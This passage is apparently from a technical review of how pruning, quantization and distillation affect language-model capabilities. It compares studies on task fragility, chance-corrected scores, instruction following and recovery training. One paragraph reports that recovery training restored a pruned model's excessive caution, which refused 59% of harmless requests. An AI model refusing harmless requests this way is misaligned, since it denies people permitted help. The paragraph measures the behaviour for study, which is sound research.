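Here c(d) is the chance-corrected score at dose d. The strength h(d) depends only on the damage, and the fragility n depends only on the task and its format. If one task is twice as fragile as another, the share of its score that it keeps is the square of the other's, so when the sturdier task is at 80%, the fragile one is at 64%. A higher dose lowers the share every task keeps but cannot change the tasks' order. The formula explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the logarithm of the scores, depending on the model and the damage.

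The effect of format was large. Under random damage, writing an answer was typically 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it, writing it in JSON 2.5 times and writing it twice about 8 times. The percentages in this table come from putting those ratios into the formula, with the fragility of choosing set to 1:

| Format | Relative fragility n | Kept at h = 0.1 | Kept at h = 0.3 | Kept at h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
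| Choosing the answer | 1 | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| Writing it | 1.5 | 86% | 64% | 41% |
| Writing it in JSON | 2.5 | 78% | 47% | 22% |
| Writing it twice | 8 | 45% | 9% | 1% |

At a strength of 0.3, a multiple-choice test alone would suggest moderate damage, while a test that required the answer twice would suggest that the capability was almost gone. But the model could be using the same knowledge in both tests.

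Most of the difference comes from the template. When the researchers accepted any output that contained the right answer, writing it twice was only 1.93 times as fragile as choosing it. By the formula, the model would then keep 56% at a strength of 0.3, not 9%. When models failed to write an answer twice, they could still give it once in 69% of cases. The number of tokens that must be exactly right doesn't explain the pattern, because JSON has more of them and is less fragile. Wang and Bagci tested four explanations based on the undamaged model's confidence in what it had to write, but none predicted which of the two formats would fail first.

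### How far the order is shared

Format turned out to shift all tasks by roughly the same factor, so it left their order mostly intact. That allowed Wang and Bagci to compare the order of tasks across kinds of damage and across models. The correlations below are medians, where 1 would mean identical relative fragilities and 0 no relation:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of random damage, same model | 0.90 |
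| Same random damage, two models | 0.83 to 0.91, depending on the damage |
| Compression and random damage, same model | 0.875 |
| Wanda, two models | 0.92 |
| SparseGPT, two models | 0.93 |
| GPTQ, two models | 0.095 |

Removing the three sturdiest tasks and the most fragile one, which could produce a high correlation by themselves, lowered the correlation between compression and random damage from 0.875 to 0.73. Randomly shuffling the task labels gave correlations below 0.19 in 95% of trials, so the order of fragility is real, though less exact among tasks in the middle. The pattern is much weaker for single questions. Two runs of the same random damage agreed only slightly on which questions a model would stop answering correctly, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.33.

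The shared order makes some losses predictable. The researchers estimated the strength of each compression setting from four tasks, then used the fragilities measured under random damage to predict accuracy on the other twelve. The median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when they assumed that every task loses the same share. Fragilities measured in other model families worked almost as well. The predictions missed the 10-point limit the researchers had set in advance, although two runs of the same random damage at the same dose also differed by about 12 points. A developer could use such a forecast to decide what to test first, but it is too imprecise to replace the tests.

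### Narrow margins and rare answers

Fragile tasks tend to be those on which the undamaged model only narrowly prefers the right answer. Wang and Bagci measured this preference by the answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most probable wrong one. Margin accounted for about 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks. The undamaged model's accuracy was a worse predictor, so difficulty alone doesn't explain which tasks fail first.

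Their explanation is that damage adds a random disturbance to the margin, and that the model's answer stays right as long as the margin is larger. From this and the formula above, they derive

n ∝ 1 / (margin)^β

and the data put β at about 2. Halving the margin would then make a task four times as fragile. If compression left a task with a margin of 4 at 90% of its score, it would leave one with a margin of 2 at 0.9⁴, or 66%. The value of β varied from 0.7 to 3.1 between models, so the square is only a rough rule. The same mechanism in reverse may explain some of the jumps in multiple-choice accuracy as models grow.

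Within a task, models tended to lose rare answers first. The researchers counted how often each country and its capital occur together in Dolma, an open collection of training text, and compared the counts with how much compression it took for the model to lose each capital. The correlation was 0.42 for capitals, 0.38 for written answers to science questions, and 0.08 for codes that the model only had to look up in the prompt. The low correlation for codes would be expected if frequency affects recall and not the writing of an answer.

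Whether a damaged model still named the right capital depended on how common the capital's name was, not the country's. When it named a wrong capital from the list, it usually chose one with a more common name than the right one. This distinction between subject and answer may explain why a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues found that compression spared facts about obscure subjects. Wu and colleagues sorted questions by the popularity of the subject, whereas the damaged models lost rare answers.

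Compression seems to first remove the kind of rare fact that small models failed to learn in Gu and colleagues' experiments. But this similarity between compressed and small models covers only facts. Wang and Bagci did not compare the order in which whole tasks fail under compression with the order in which they appear as models grow, which would directly test whether compression undoes the effects of scale.

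Different kinds of knowledge also varied in how well they survived compression. Recall of capital cities had some of the largest margins and was among the last abilities the models lost, while the knowledge questions in MMLU were more fragile than the average task. Arithmetic became more fragile with each number added to the sum.

### Where the shared order fails

GPTQ is the clearest exception. Within a model, it roughly followed the order found under random damage, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.90, but across models the two orders were almost unrelated. The test covered only six pairs of models, with three or four GPTQ settings for each. The mismatch across models may mean that rounding affects each model differently, or only that there were too few doses to measure fragility well.

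Removing a block of neighboring layers near the end of the model also gave a different order. The comparison with random noise worked in only three models, with correlations of 0.54, 0.53 and −0.04. In those models, the random kinds of damage correlated with each other at 0.86 or higher. Some depth-pruning methods remove such a block, so the shared order may not apply to them.

Wang and Bagci also tested four tasks that require long answers: mathematics with written reasoning, programming, function calling and instruction following (measured by IFEval). They ranked each task by fragility among all the others, first under random noise and then under Wanda. They had predicted that at least 75% of the 16 combinations of task and model would stay within 25 percentile points of their rank under random noise, but only 10 of the 16 did. Mathematics became more fragile under Wanda in three of the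 four models.

IFEval always ranked in the most robust quarter, but this is weaker evidence that instruction following survives than it seems. The ranking included every task in the JSON and write-twice formats, which fail early as compression increases and so raise IFEval's rank. A damaged model can also satisfy some IFEval constraints by accident.

### No fixed order across twelve models

A month earlier, in October 2026, Cheng, Wu and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, finding that compression damages capabilities in no fixed order.

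The researchers gave each model a question and a reference answer and measured the loss on that answer, rather than scoring the model's own answer. The loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the reference answer's tokens, so an increase of 0.69 nats means that the typical probability of a token has halved. They used 64 examples each of mathematics, programming and questions that require combining several facts. In the main comparison, they took twelve public models of up to 32 billion parameters and either deleted the 30% of weights closest to zero or rounded all weights to 4 bits.

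| Model | Pruning to 70%: mathematics, code, questions | 4 bits: mathematics, code, questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.00, −0.09, −0.79 | 0.13, 0.19, 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.83, 1.47, 0.24 | 0.72, 0.50, −0.27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.04, 4.69, 3.59 | 0.33, 0.23, −0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.68, 0.77, 2.89 | 0.94, 0.58, 1.28 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.02 |

The numbers are changes in loss in nats, so a negative number means the model predicted the reference answers better after compression. Question answering was the least damaged capability when Qwen3 4B was pruned, but the most damaged when the same model was quantized to 4 bits and when Gemma 4 31B was pruned. Larger models were not reliably less damaged. Pruning damaged Gemma 3 27B far more than the 4B model but barely affected OLMo 3 32B.

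#### The pruning formula

For mathematics and programming, the loss followed a regular curve as the pruning increased. If d is the share of weights that remain, the increase in loss is approximately

ΔL = A × ((1 − d) / 0.3)^γ

where A is the increase after deleting 30% of the weights. Cheng and colleagues fitted this to Pythia checkpoints of 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, saved at three points in training, and found γ = 3.75 for mathematics and 3.05 for programming. With γ = 3.75, deleting 10% of the weights causes under 2% of A, deleting 20% causes 22%, and deleting 40% causes 294%. The curve is therefore almost flat at first and then climbs steeply. They estimate A from the model's size, its number of pretraining tokens and its loss before pruning.

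Because models share the same shape, a researcher can measure it with fewer experiments. After fitting at only two levels of pruning per model, the formula predicted the change in loss on four new Pythia checkpoints with an average error of 0.07 nats for mathematics and 0.10 for programming. But the values of A do not carry over to other model families. The Pythia version was wrong by 0.72 and 1.88 nats when applied to OLMo 2 without refitting.

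The formula has much the same structure as Wang and Bagci's, with one factor that depends on the amount of damage and another that sets how much a given capability declines. A single value of γ for all capabilities also fitted nearly as well as separate ones. However, A depends heavily on the model, and question answering fits no such curve. In the Pythia models, the typical loss on questions fell when 10% to 40% of the weights were deleted and rose at 45%.

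#### The threshold in bit width

In most models, the damage from quantization jumped between 4 and 3 bits. At 8 and 6 bits, the loss stayed within 0.01 nats of the original in every model. At 4 bits it changed moderately, as the table shows. At 3 bits, 12 of 14 models collapsed. The loss on mathematics in Gemma 3 4B, for example, rose by 0.72 nats at 4 bits and by 21.73 at 3. The two exceptions were OLMo 3 models, and in the 32B version the rise at 3 bits was only 0.68.

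Simple rounding allows seven steps on each side of zero at 4 bits but only three at 3 bits, so each step becomes 2.3 times as large. At 3 bits, the Pythia models lost more when larger groups of weights shared a step size, so bit width alone doesn't determine the damage. At 4 and 5 bits, group size made little difference. This is consistent with the 2024 finding that models keep their abilities at 4 bits and lose them at 2. With the simplest kind of rounding, the sharp drop comes between 4 and 3 bits.

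### Whether the measures explain the disagreement

Loss on a reference answer can improve without accuracy improving. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.001 and a wrong token a much higher one. If pruning spreads the probability more evenly and raises the correct token to 0.01, the loss at that token falls by 2.3 nats, but the answer is still wrong. Cheng and colleagues found four pruned versions of OLMo 3 32B in which the loss on questions had improved but the share of exactly correct answers had not.

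The direction of the change in the weights helps explain some of the improvements. Multiplying each deleted weight's change by the slope of the loss, and summing the results, predicted that the loss on questions in Qwen3 4B would fall by 0.83 nats, close to the measured 0.79. Removing the weights nearest zero in this model happened to make the reference answers more likely. The same calculation correctly predicted whether the loss would rise or fall in only 68% of the mildly pruned cases, so it is a partial explanation.

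The difference in measures therefore explains only some of the disagreement, mainly the apparent gains in question answering. Across seven pruned models, a single curve was enough to relate loss to accuracy for mathematics, programming and question answering, which suggests that loss is not misleading in general. Whether pruning hurt mathematics or programming more also varied from model to model, and this variation didn't involve any improvement in loss. Pruning hurt programming more in Gemma 3 4B but mathematics more in the 12B version (0.68 nats against 0.46).

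The choice of tasks probably matters more. Mathematics with full solutions and programming both have long answers, and Wang and Bagci also found no stable order for those tasks. Their claim covers short answers, which Cheng and colleagues tested much less. Three capabilities are also too few to reveal an order that holds only on average over 16 tasks, especially if the three are similarly fragile.

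The pruning method also contributed. The twelve-model comparison deleted the smallest weights, which does far more damage than Wanda. Cheng and colleagues tried Wanda on two models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. At every level tested that removed half the weights or more, both models lost the most on programming, then on mathematics, and improved on questions. Their results had often differed when the smallest weights were deleted. Two models are too few to settle the matter, but these results fit Wang and Bagci's finding that results agree well across models under Wanda. A clean test would score the same compressed models on the same short-answer tasks by both loss and accuracy.

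### Knowledge, reasoning and instruction following

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared pruning, quantization and distillation on more than 40 datasets and reported a "knowledge bias", in which factual recall largely survived while reasoning, performance in other languages and instruction following declined. For example, after half its weights were pruned with Wanda, Llama 3.1 8B retained 84% of its knowledge scores, 40% of its reasoning scores and 73% of its score on IFBench, a newer test of instruction following similar to IFEval. The two 3-billion-parameter models in the study showed a similar pattern.

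However, the knowledge tests were multiple-choice, while most of the reasoning tests and IFBench required written answers, and the retention figures do not correct for guessing. Wang and Bagci reviewed 20 earlier studies for this problem. In nine of the 13 rankings they could recompute, the gap between abilities shrank, disappeared or reversed after they corrected for chance or compared results within one format. One of the nine came from Men and colleagues, who reported that summarization collapsed in a 7-billion-parameter model. In the same study's 13-billion-parameter models, summarization scores fell by 25% to 39%, while scores on yes-or-no questions fell by 55% to 61% once corrected for chance.

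*Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2024) covered 11 model families from 125 million to 180 billion parameters. Before correction, quantizing to 3 bits seemed to damage written mathematics much more than MMLU. After correction, the loss at 7 billion parameters was 42% on mathematics and 38% on MMLU, compared with 34% and 17% at 13 billion, and 14% and 10% at 70 billion. The gap remained clear only at 13 billion, and the 70-billion-parameter model lost the least on both tests.

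The same correction changes part of the UNICOMP result. This table applies it to the published MMLU scores and lists them beside the scores on IFBench and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics with written solutions. "2:4" means the method deletes two of every four neighboring weights, a pattern that some hardware can exploit.

| Model and method | MMLU, uncorrected | MMLU, chance-corrected | GSM8K | IFBench |
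|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda 50% | 66% | 43% | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SparseGPT 50% | 79% | 64% | 48% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda 2:4 | 45% | 7% | 6% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTQ 4-bit | 100% | 100% | 93% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Wanda 50% | 93% | 90% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SparseGPT 50% | 93% | 89% | 86% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Wanda 2:4 | 76% | 63% | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPTQ 4-bit | 99% | 98% | 100% | 91% |

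The evidence that compression damages instruction following more than knowledge is weak. In pruned Llama, instruction following held up better than MMLU after correcting for guessing. In Qwen, it held up worse than MMLU at 50% pruning but better under the 2:4 pattern. The original models also passed only about 28% and 30% of the IFBench prompts, so the drop from 28.3% to 25.3% for 4-bit Llama could easily be sampling error. The greater loss on mathematics is better supported for pruning, although it was small in Qwen at 50%.

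On harder mathematics, too, 4-bit models are not always as good as the originals. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPTQ lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 30.2% to 19.8%, while Qwen2.5 7B only fell from 75.6% to 72.6%. Compression generally reduced the accuracy of smaller reasoning models more than that of larger ones. Pruning left Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters with 6% to 25% of their GSM8K scores, and quantization lowered small models' scores by up to 30%.

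The losses also depend on the text that the compression method uses to decide which weights matter. Wanda and SparseGPT normally use ordinary web text. When von Rad and colleagues replaced it with mathematics and science questions, pruned Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55%, while its knowledge scores held up. Some of the new text came from GSM8K itself, which may account for part of the gain. Quantized models did not improve significantly. Wang and Bagci used web text for all their compression experiments, so other text might have changed the order they found. But random damage, which uses no sample text, gave nearly the same order, so the choice of text probably changes the position of some capabilities but doesn't determine the whole order.

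## Instruction following under pruning, and how much retraining restores

Two studies of Llama models reached opposite conclusions about what pruning does to instruction following. Salim and colleagues removed attention heads and MLP channels from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and concluded that instruction following is the first capability to collapse. At 30% pruning, the model's IFEval score fell from 0.74 to 0.41, and it largely lost the ability to write JSON that fits a given schema. Its scores on knowledge and reasoning declined slowly and were still more than half their original values at 50% pruning. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, found the reverse in the base versions of Llama-3.2-1B and 3B. Removing 60% of the 1B model's MLP neurons raised its IFEval score by 3.3 points and lowered its MMLU score to about the level of guessing.

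The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Martra's base models could hardly follow instructions even before pruning, and models can earn points by guessing on the knowledge tests that Salim and colleagues used.

### Base models with little to lose

Martra also pruned the instruct version of the 1B model, where instruction following was not robust at all:

| Llama-3.2-1B | MLP neurons removed | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
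|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 0.104 | 0.311 | 0.066 |
| Base | 40% | 0.152 | 0.269 | 0.021 |
| Base | 60% | 0.137 | 0.255 | 0.021 |
| Instruct | 0% | 0.364 | 0.456 | 0.339 |
| Instruct | 40% | 0.146 | 0.261 | 0.017 |
| Instruct | 60% | 0.137 | 0.246 | 0.019 |

The instruct model lost 22.7 points on IFEval and ended at the same score as the pruned base model. Martra concludes that pruning removed what instruction tuning had added and left the base model's ability intact, perhaps because this method first deletes the neurons where tuning stores its changes. If so, the two studies are consistent, because a base model lacks the part of the capability that pruning removes.

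However, the equal scores are weak evidence for that explanation. The two models' scores also converged on MMLU, at about the level of guessing, and on GSM8K, near zero. Two models that have lost nearly all their abilities will score alike, even if tuning had once improved one of them.

It is also doubtful that the base model's ability to follow instructions survived pruning, or that IFEval measured any such ability. The model passed 56 of the 541 prompts before pruning and 74 (a score of 0.137) after losing 60% of its MLP neurons, when it could barely predict text. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the intact model typically gave the right word a probability of about 1 in 6, and the pruned model about 1 in 2,900. Such a damaged model has not become better at following instructions, so the extra passes were probably accidental, and 0.137 is probably close to what a broken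 Llama-3.2-1B scores on IFEval.

Martra noticed a similar false gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The 1B base model's score rose from 0.377 to 0.466 on the version that adds up the probabilities of all true answers, but stayed at about 0.23 on the version that requires picking the single correct answer. Pruning probably just made the model's probabilities more even.

### What the two studies deleted

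Martra removed only MLP neurons and chose them from their weights alone. Each neuron in these models has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and its score is the sum of their ranges:

importance = (largest gate weight − smallest gate weight) + (largest up weight − smallest up weight)

If a neuron's gate weights run from −0.3 to 0.5 and its up weights from −0.2 to 0.2, its importance is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Salim and colleagues also removed attention heads, and used sample text to estimate how much the model's loss depends on each unit.

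The choice of pruning rule can make a large difference. At 10% pruning, Martra's chosen rule raised the 1B model's perplexity on LAMBADA (the inverse of the typical probability the model gives the right word) from 5 to 18, while three other rules based only on weights raised it to between 407 and 1,523. Neither study tried the other's rule, so it is unclear how much of the difference between their results comes from the rule.

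The two studies pruned closer amounts than it appears from the percentages. MLP neurons hold about two thirds of the parameters of Llama-3.2-1B, so removing 40% of them removes about 26% of the whole model. After that pruning, the instruct model kept 40% of its IFEval score. The 8B model kept 55% after losing 30% of its heads and channels. The two studies therefore found similar losses for instruct models.

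### Instruction following compared with knowledge

The claim that instruction following collapses first also depends on how well the other capabilities survive pruning. Salim and colleagues measured knowledge and reasoning mostly with multiple-choice tests and did not correct for guessing. Guessing scores 31% on average on eight of their nine tests, so a model that averaged 62% before pruning could be reduced to guessing and still keep half its score.

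They published full scores for another series of runs on a single Llama model, which allows a correction. In that series they varied the text used to choose what to delete, taking it either from books or from GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The knowledge columns average MMLU and two sets of science questions, and every figure is a share of the original score:

| Pruned | Sample text | IFEval | Knowledge, uncorrected | Knowledge, chance-corrected | GSM8K |
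|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Books | 92% | 93% | 86% | 26% |
| 30% | Books | 70% | 68% | 40% | 6% |
| 50% | Books | 37% | 52% | 11% | 2% |
| 10% | Mathematics | 93% | 94% | 88% | 98% |
| 30% | Mathematics | 71% | 73% | 51% | 70% |
| 50% | Mathematics | 40% | 54% | 15% | 27% |

After correction, knowledge declined more than instruction following at every level. Mathematics declined first, by a wide margin, when the sample text came from books, but was the least damaged of the three at 10% when the text came from mathematics problems. Instruction following declined at nearly the same rate with both kinds of text. Subtracting accidental passes from the IFEval scores would narrow instruction following's lead over knowledge, but this series does not support the claim that instruction following declines first, though that may still be true of the 8B model.

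Salim and colleagues make a better case that pruned models often fail to respond properly. They counted a response as degenerate if it was so repetitive that it compressed to under 30% of its length, or if one three-word sequence made up more than half of it. For example, one pruned model that was asked for a person's age wrote a long chain of additions of 3 and then answered 9. At 50% pruning, between half and 70% of the responses to IFEval prompts were degenerate, whichever text had guided the pruning. On GSM8K, the share rose from 0.3% to 27%, but degenerate responses made up only 30% of the wrong answers, so most wrong answers were coherent.

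Which capability declines more can also depend on how heavily the model is pruned. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. With six experts per token, the model kept 97.5% of its knowledge score and a larger share of its score on mathematics and programming. With two, it kept 60.4% of its knowledge score but 13.5% of its score on mathematics and programming. The knowledge tests were multiple choice, so guessing may account for part of the 60.4%.

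### Six capabilities in four small models

Dhoka and colleagues compared six capabilities in four instruct models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They used Block Influence to remove two of sixteen layers from the Llama and OLMo models, seven of 28 from Qwen and four of 24 from SmolLM2, so the table shows which capabilities suffered most within each model, not which model is the sturdiest:

| Retention after pruning | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
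|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Structured output (JSON) | 6% | 4% | 21% | 49% |
| Instruction following | 43% | 20% | 33% | 66% |
| Safety, uncorrected | 75% | 80% | 77% | 85% |
| Safety, chance-corrected | 39% | 37% | 29% | 64% |
| Knowledge, uncorrected | 76% | 57% | 87% | 72% |
| Knowledge, chance-corrected | −5% | 24% | 68% | 9% |

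The safety score is the average of how often a model refuses unsafe requests and how often it answers harmless ones, so a model that refuses every request or answers every request scores 50%.

The researchers ranked the capabilities by damage in each of the four models and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. W was 0.92 before correcting for guessing and 0.62 after. Much of the original agreement came from the tests. Guessing earns a high score on the safety and knowledge tests, so these ranked as the two least damaged capabilities in every model, regardless of the real loss. After correction, knowledge was among the most damaged capabilities in Llama and the least damaged in SmolLM2. The knowledge figure for OLMo is nearly as imprecise as the one for Llama, because OLMo also started close to chance on MMLU, at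 0.11 above it.

Function calling and mathematics still collapse after the correction. Instruction following had the best average rank of the six, the opposite of what Salim and colleagues reported. Accidental passes may again account for part of that rank. If a broken Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.137 on IFEval, subtracting that score lowers the Llama model's retention from 43% to about 18%.

### Lost or blocked

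When a capability disappears after pruning, it may be lost, meaning that the remaining weights no longer contain what the model needs for it. The model then has to learn it again. But the capability may only be blocked, meaning that the weights still contain what it needs and some other problem keeps it from showing, such as a distorted signal between layers or an inability to produce the expected answer format. In that case, a small repair can restore it.

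Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, drew an early version of this distinction between forgotten and displaced knowledge. They reasoned that a better prompt can redirect a model to knowledge it still has, while restoring forgotten knowledge requires changing the weights. On two compressed models of about 7 billion parameters, trained prompts did as well as retraining or slightly better, and they concluded that the knowledge was mostly displaced. But the best methods raised average accuracy by only about 1 point after quantization and 0.37 points after pruning, which is weak evidence of whether the missing knowledge was displaced or forgotten. The prompts were also trained on about 41 million tokens, so they could have carried some information themselves.

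Repairs that involve no training give better evidence of what survives pruning. When layers are removed from the middle of a model, the next layer receives activations of a magnitude it never received in training. *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025) corrects this mismatch with a linear operation at the cut, and *Ghosted Layers* (2026) calculates a more general one from a small sample of text. Both improve accuracy on several models. A single linear operation is unlikely to encode the skill of writing a function call, so any ability it restores was probably still in the remaining layers. Dhoka and colleagues found that the first method restored some of their models' function calling and structured output, but much less than training did, so the mismatch at the cut explains only some of the damage.

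Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, ran the same yes-or-no questions through LLaMA-7B before and after deleting half its weights. They recorded how the outputs of selected attention heads differed, then added the main components of the average difference back to the pruned model, which restored much of its accuracy. Because the added vectors came from the unpruned model, the experiment does not show that the pruned model still contained everything it needed. But the vectors were the same for every question, so they could not have supplied the individual answers. The pruned model must still have distinguished the questions to some extent, though the repair may only have corrected a bias toward "yes" or "no".

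In some failures, the capability is clearly blocked rather than removed. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that pruned models specialized in mathematics or programming sometimes wrote the correct answer and then could not stop generating text.

### What a million tokens restored

Dhoka and colleagues gave their pruned models recovery training on a million tokens, divided equally among six sets of examples. Five sets matched the tested skills other than knowledge, and the sixth was general. For each set, the unpruned model wrote the responses, and the researchers kept only those that showed the skill, such as a correct final answer. They trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They also ran a longer version with 4.48 million tokens:

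| Retention after pruning, 1M tokens and 4.48M tokens | Instruction following | Function calling | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43%, 67%, 70% | 0%, 88%, 90% | 7%, 38%, 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20%, 58%, 59% | 0%, 54%, 62% | 0%, 21%, 29% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 33%, 70%, 77% | 5%, 93%, 77% | 6%, 15%, 34% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 66%, 71%, 73% | 4%, 97%, 98% | 2%, 21%, 37% |

Function calling was among the capabilities most damaged by pruning, but retraining restored it almost completely in three of the models, so the size of a loss is a poor predictor of how hard it is to repair. Instruction following made most of its gains in the first million tokens of retraining and barely improved after that. Mathematics remained the weakest capability in every model, even though its training examples came from the same collection as the test.

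Which weights the researchers trained also mattered. When they retrained only the last three layers in full, average retention across the six capabilities (counting any value above 1 as 1) was 0.05 to 0.18 lower in three of the four models. This drop was larger than the gain from the additional 3.48 million tokens in any model.

### The slow return of mathematics

Dhoka and colleagues tried to predict each capability's recovery from short trial runs of up to 300,000 tokens. They fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

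retention after x tokens = r₀ + a × (1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here r₀ is the retention right after pruning, a is the largest possible gain, and τ is the number of relevant tokens needed to reach 63% of that gain. For mathematics, the largest possible gain estimated from the trial runs was 0.10 in Qwen and 0.04 in SmolLM2, but longer training brought those models to retentions of 0.29 and 0.34. The forecast for Llama was too high, since it predicted full recovery and retention reached only 0.58. A short experiment therefore can't distinguish a capability that returns slowly from one that will never return.

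Longer training on mathematics alone does not close the gap either. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the layers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained all the remaining weights on about 54,000 solutions that the unpruned models had written for GSM8K training problems. Llama 3.1 8B's score on the test problems rose from 0.9% to at most 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning. The solutions used to train these two models were highly accurate, so errors in them don't explain the shortfall.

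To test whether the models had lost arithmetic itself or only the ability to write out a solution, the researchers asked questions with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" Pruning lowered Qwen's accuracy on these questions from 96% to 37%, and recovery training on general instruction data raised it to 74%. A model that answers with one digit can't ramble or lose track of a long solution, so the drop is good evidence that pruning damaged a computation. The partial recovery doesn't show whether the model repaired the old computation or learned a new one.

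After pruning and retraining, Qwen was worse at reasoning as well as calculation. Shrestha and colleagues had an AI judge sort 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the original model and 100 from the pruned and retrained version. Logic errors made up 67 of the first set and 66 of the second, while errors of arithmetic alone rose from 14 to 23. The researchers took this as a sign that calculation had suffered more than reasoning. But the retrained model got roughly 71% of questions wrong, compared with 11% before pruning. Out of every 100 questions, logic errors therefore rose from about 7 to about 47, and errors of arithmetic alone from between 1 and 2 to about 16.

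Ten times as much general recovery data raised Qwen's retention on GSM8K from 33% to 54%, but its average over four tests that require written output rose only from 47% to 48%, because programming from descriptions and summarization got worse. The most heavily retrained model in the study is a public NVIDIA model, made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and then distilling on about 94 billion tokens. After the researchers trained it further on instruction data, it kept 49% of its GSM8K score. NVIDIA reported better results after additional tuning on mathematics and code, so 49% may not be the most that retraining can restore.

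### Why instruction data helped most

Salim and colleagues compared recovery training on general instructions, mathematics problems and a mixture of the two, with 1.5 million tokens from each dataset. The pruned models generated their own responses and learned to match the probabilities of a larger model, Gemma 3 12B. Training on instructions raised the overall average by 0.010, training on the mixture by 0.009 and training on mathematics by 0.005. These gains are tiny, possibly because the learning rate was a twentieth of the one Dhoka and colleagues used when they retrained whole layers.

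They attribute the order to pruned models often failing to give a coherent response, which lowers their scores on every test with written answers. Instruction data trains models to respond coherently. Some of the individual results fit this explanation. When 20% of a model was pruned, with both kinds of sample text used to choose the units, instruction data raised GSM8K accuracy from 0.556 to 0.600, while mathematics problems raised it only to 0.581. At 50% pruning, instruction data barely changed GSM8K accuracy, raising it from 0.105 to 0.107. Restoring coherent responses presumably helps only if the model can still solve the problem.

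Even the benefit for instruction following depended on which text had guided the pruning. At 50% pruning, training on instruction data raised the average IFEval score from 0.309 to 0.403 when mathematics problems had guided the pruning, but had no effect when books had guided it. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

### What fast recovery proves

A million tokens is far too little to teach a new network to write English, let alone function calls. Fast recovery therefore shows that the pruned model kept most of its underlying language ability. The specific skill may still have been lost in pruning, because training can teach it again. After recovery training, Dhoka and colleagues' Llama model produced valid structured output 49% more often than before pruning, so it had learned something the original model did not do reliably.

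Relearning is an especially plausible explanation for instruction following. The recovery data of Dhoka and colleagues contained at most 1,000 instruction-following examples. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, training on 1,030 responses without their instructions was enough to make base models follow instructions, and those models had no earlier tuning to recover. Pruning could therefore erase everything that tuning had added, and the same short training might still restore instruction following, provided the model kept the links between requests and responses that it learned in pretraining.

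The safety results also depend heavily on the recovery data. The four models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe requests before pruning, and between 29% and 51% after it. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests, but also 51% of harmless ones. Recovery training that included that model's own safety responses restored the excessive caution, and the retrained model refused 59% of harmless requests. Training on a mixture without safety examples produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

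Retraining can also restore concepts that researchers removed on purpose, which makes lasting removal difficult. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports that after models trained to recognize names lost the neurons most important for particular concepts, they regained their performance within a few passes over the data.

A better test would prune an instruct model and its base model in the same way, then give both the same recovery training. If the instruct model needed fewer examples to learn to follow instructions, some of its earlier tuning must have survived. If both learned at the same rate, the training was probably teaching the skill from scratch. Neither Salim and colleagues nor Dhoka and colleagues ran this comparison, so their results don't show whether pruning removed instruction following or only blocked it.

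## What distilled students keep and lose

Unlike pruning and quantization, distillation trains a student only on the teacher's outputs for the training text. The student may compute the same answers in a different way, and training does not require it to learn abilities that aren't needed to produce those outputs.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a lossy projection. Write Φ(M, x) for everything one could observe about model M on input x, such as its answer, the probabilities of the alternatives and whether it declines to answer when unsure. Training compares only a selection P of these observations, and only on certain inputs:

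P Φ(student, x) ≈ P Φ(teacher, x)

A distilled student could match its teacher's answers and still differ from it in other ways, such as being much more confident when it is wrong. Wang cites tests of distilled code models that found up to 62% discrepancies in behavior that accuracy scores had not revealed. Developers can also use this gap between student and teacher to remove a capability on purpose.

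The argument shows only that losses are possible. Even when a student differs from its teacher, distillation may not be the cause, because the student is also smaller. Comparing the student with a model of the same size, trained on the same text without a teacher, isolates the teacher's effect. If only the student has a capability, the teacher is the cause. If both models lack it, the cause is more likely their size or the training text.

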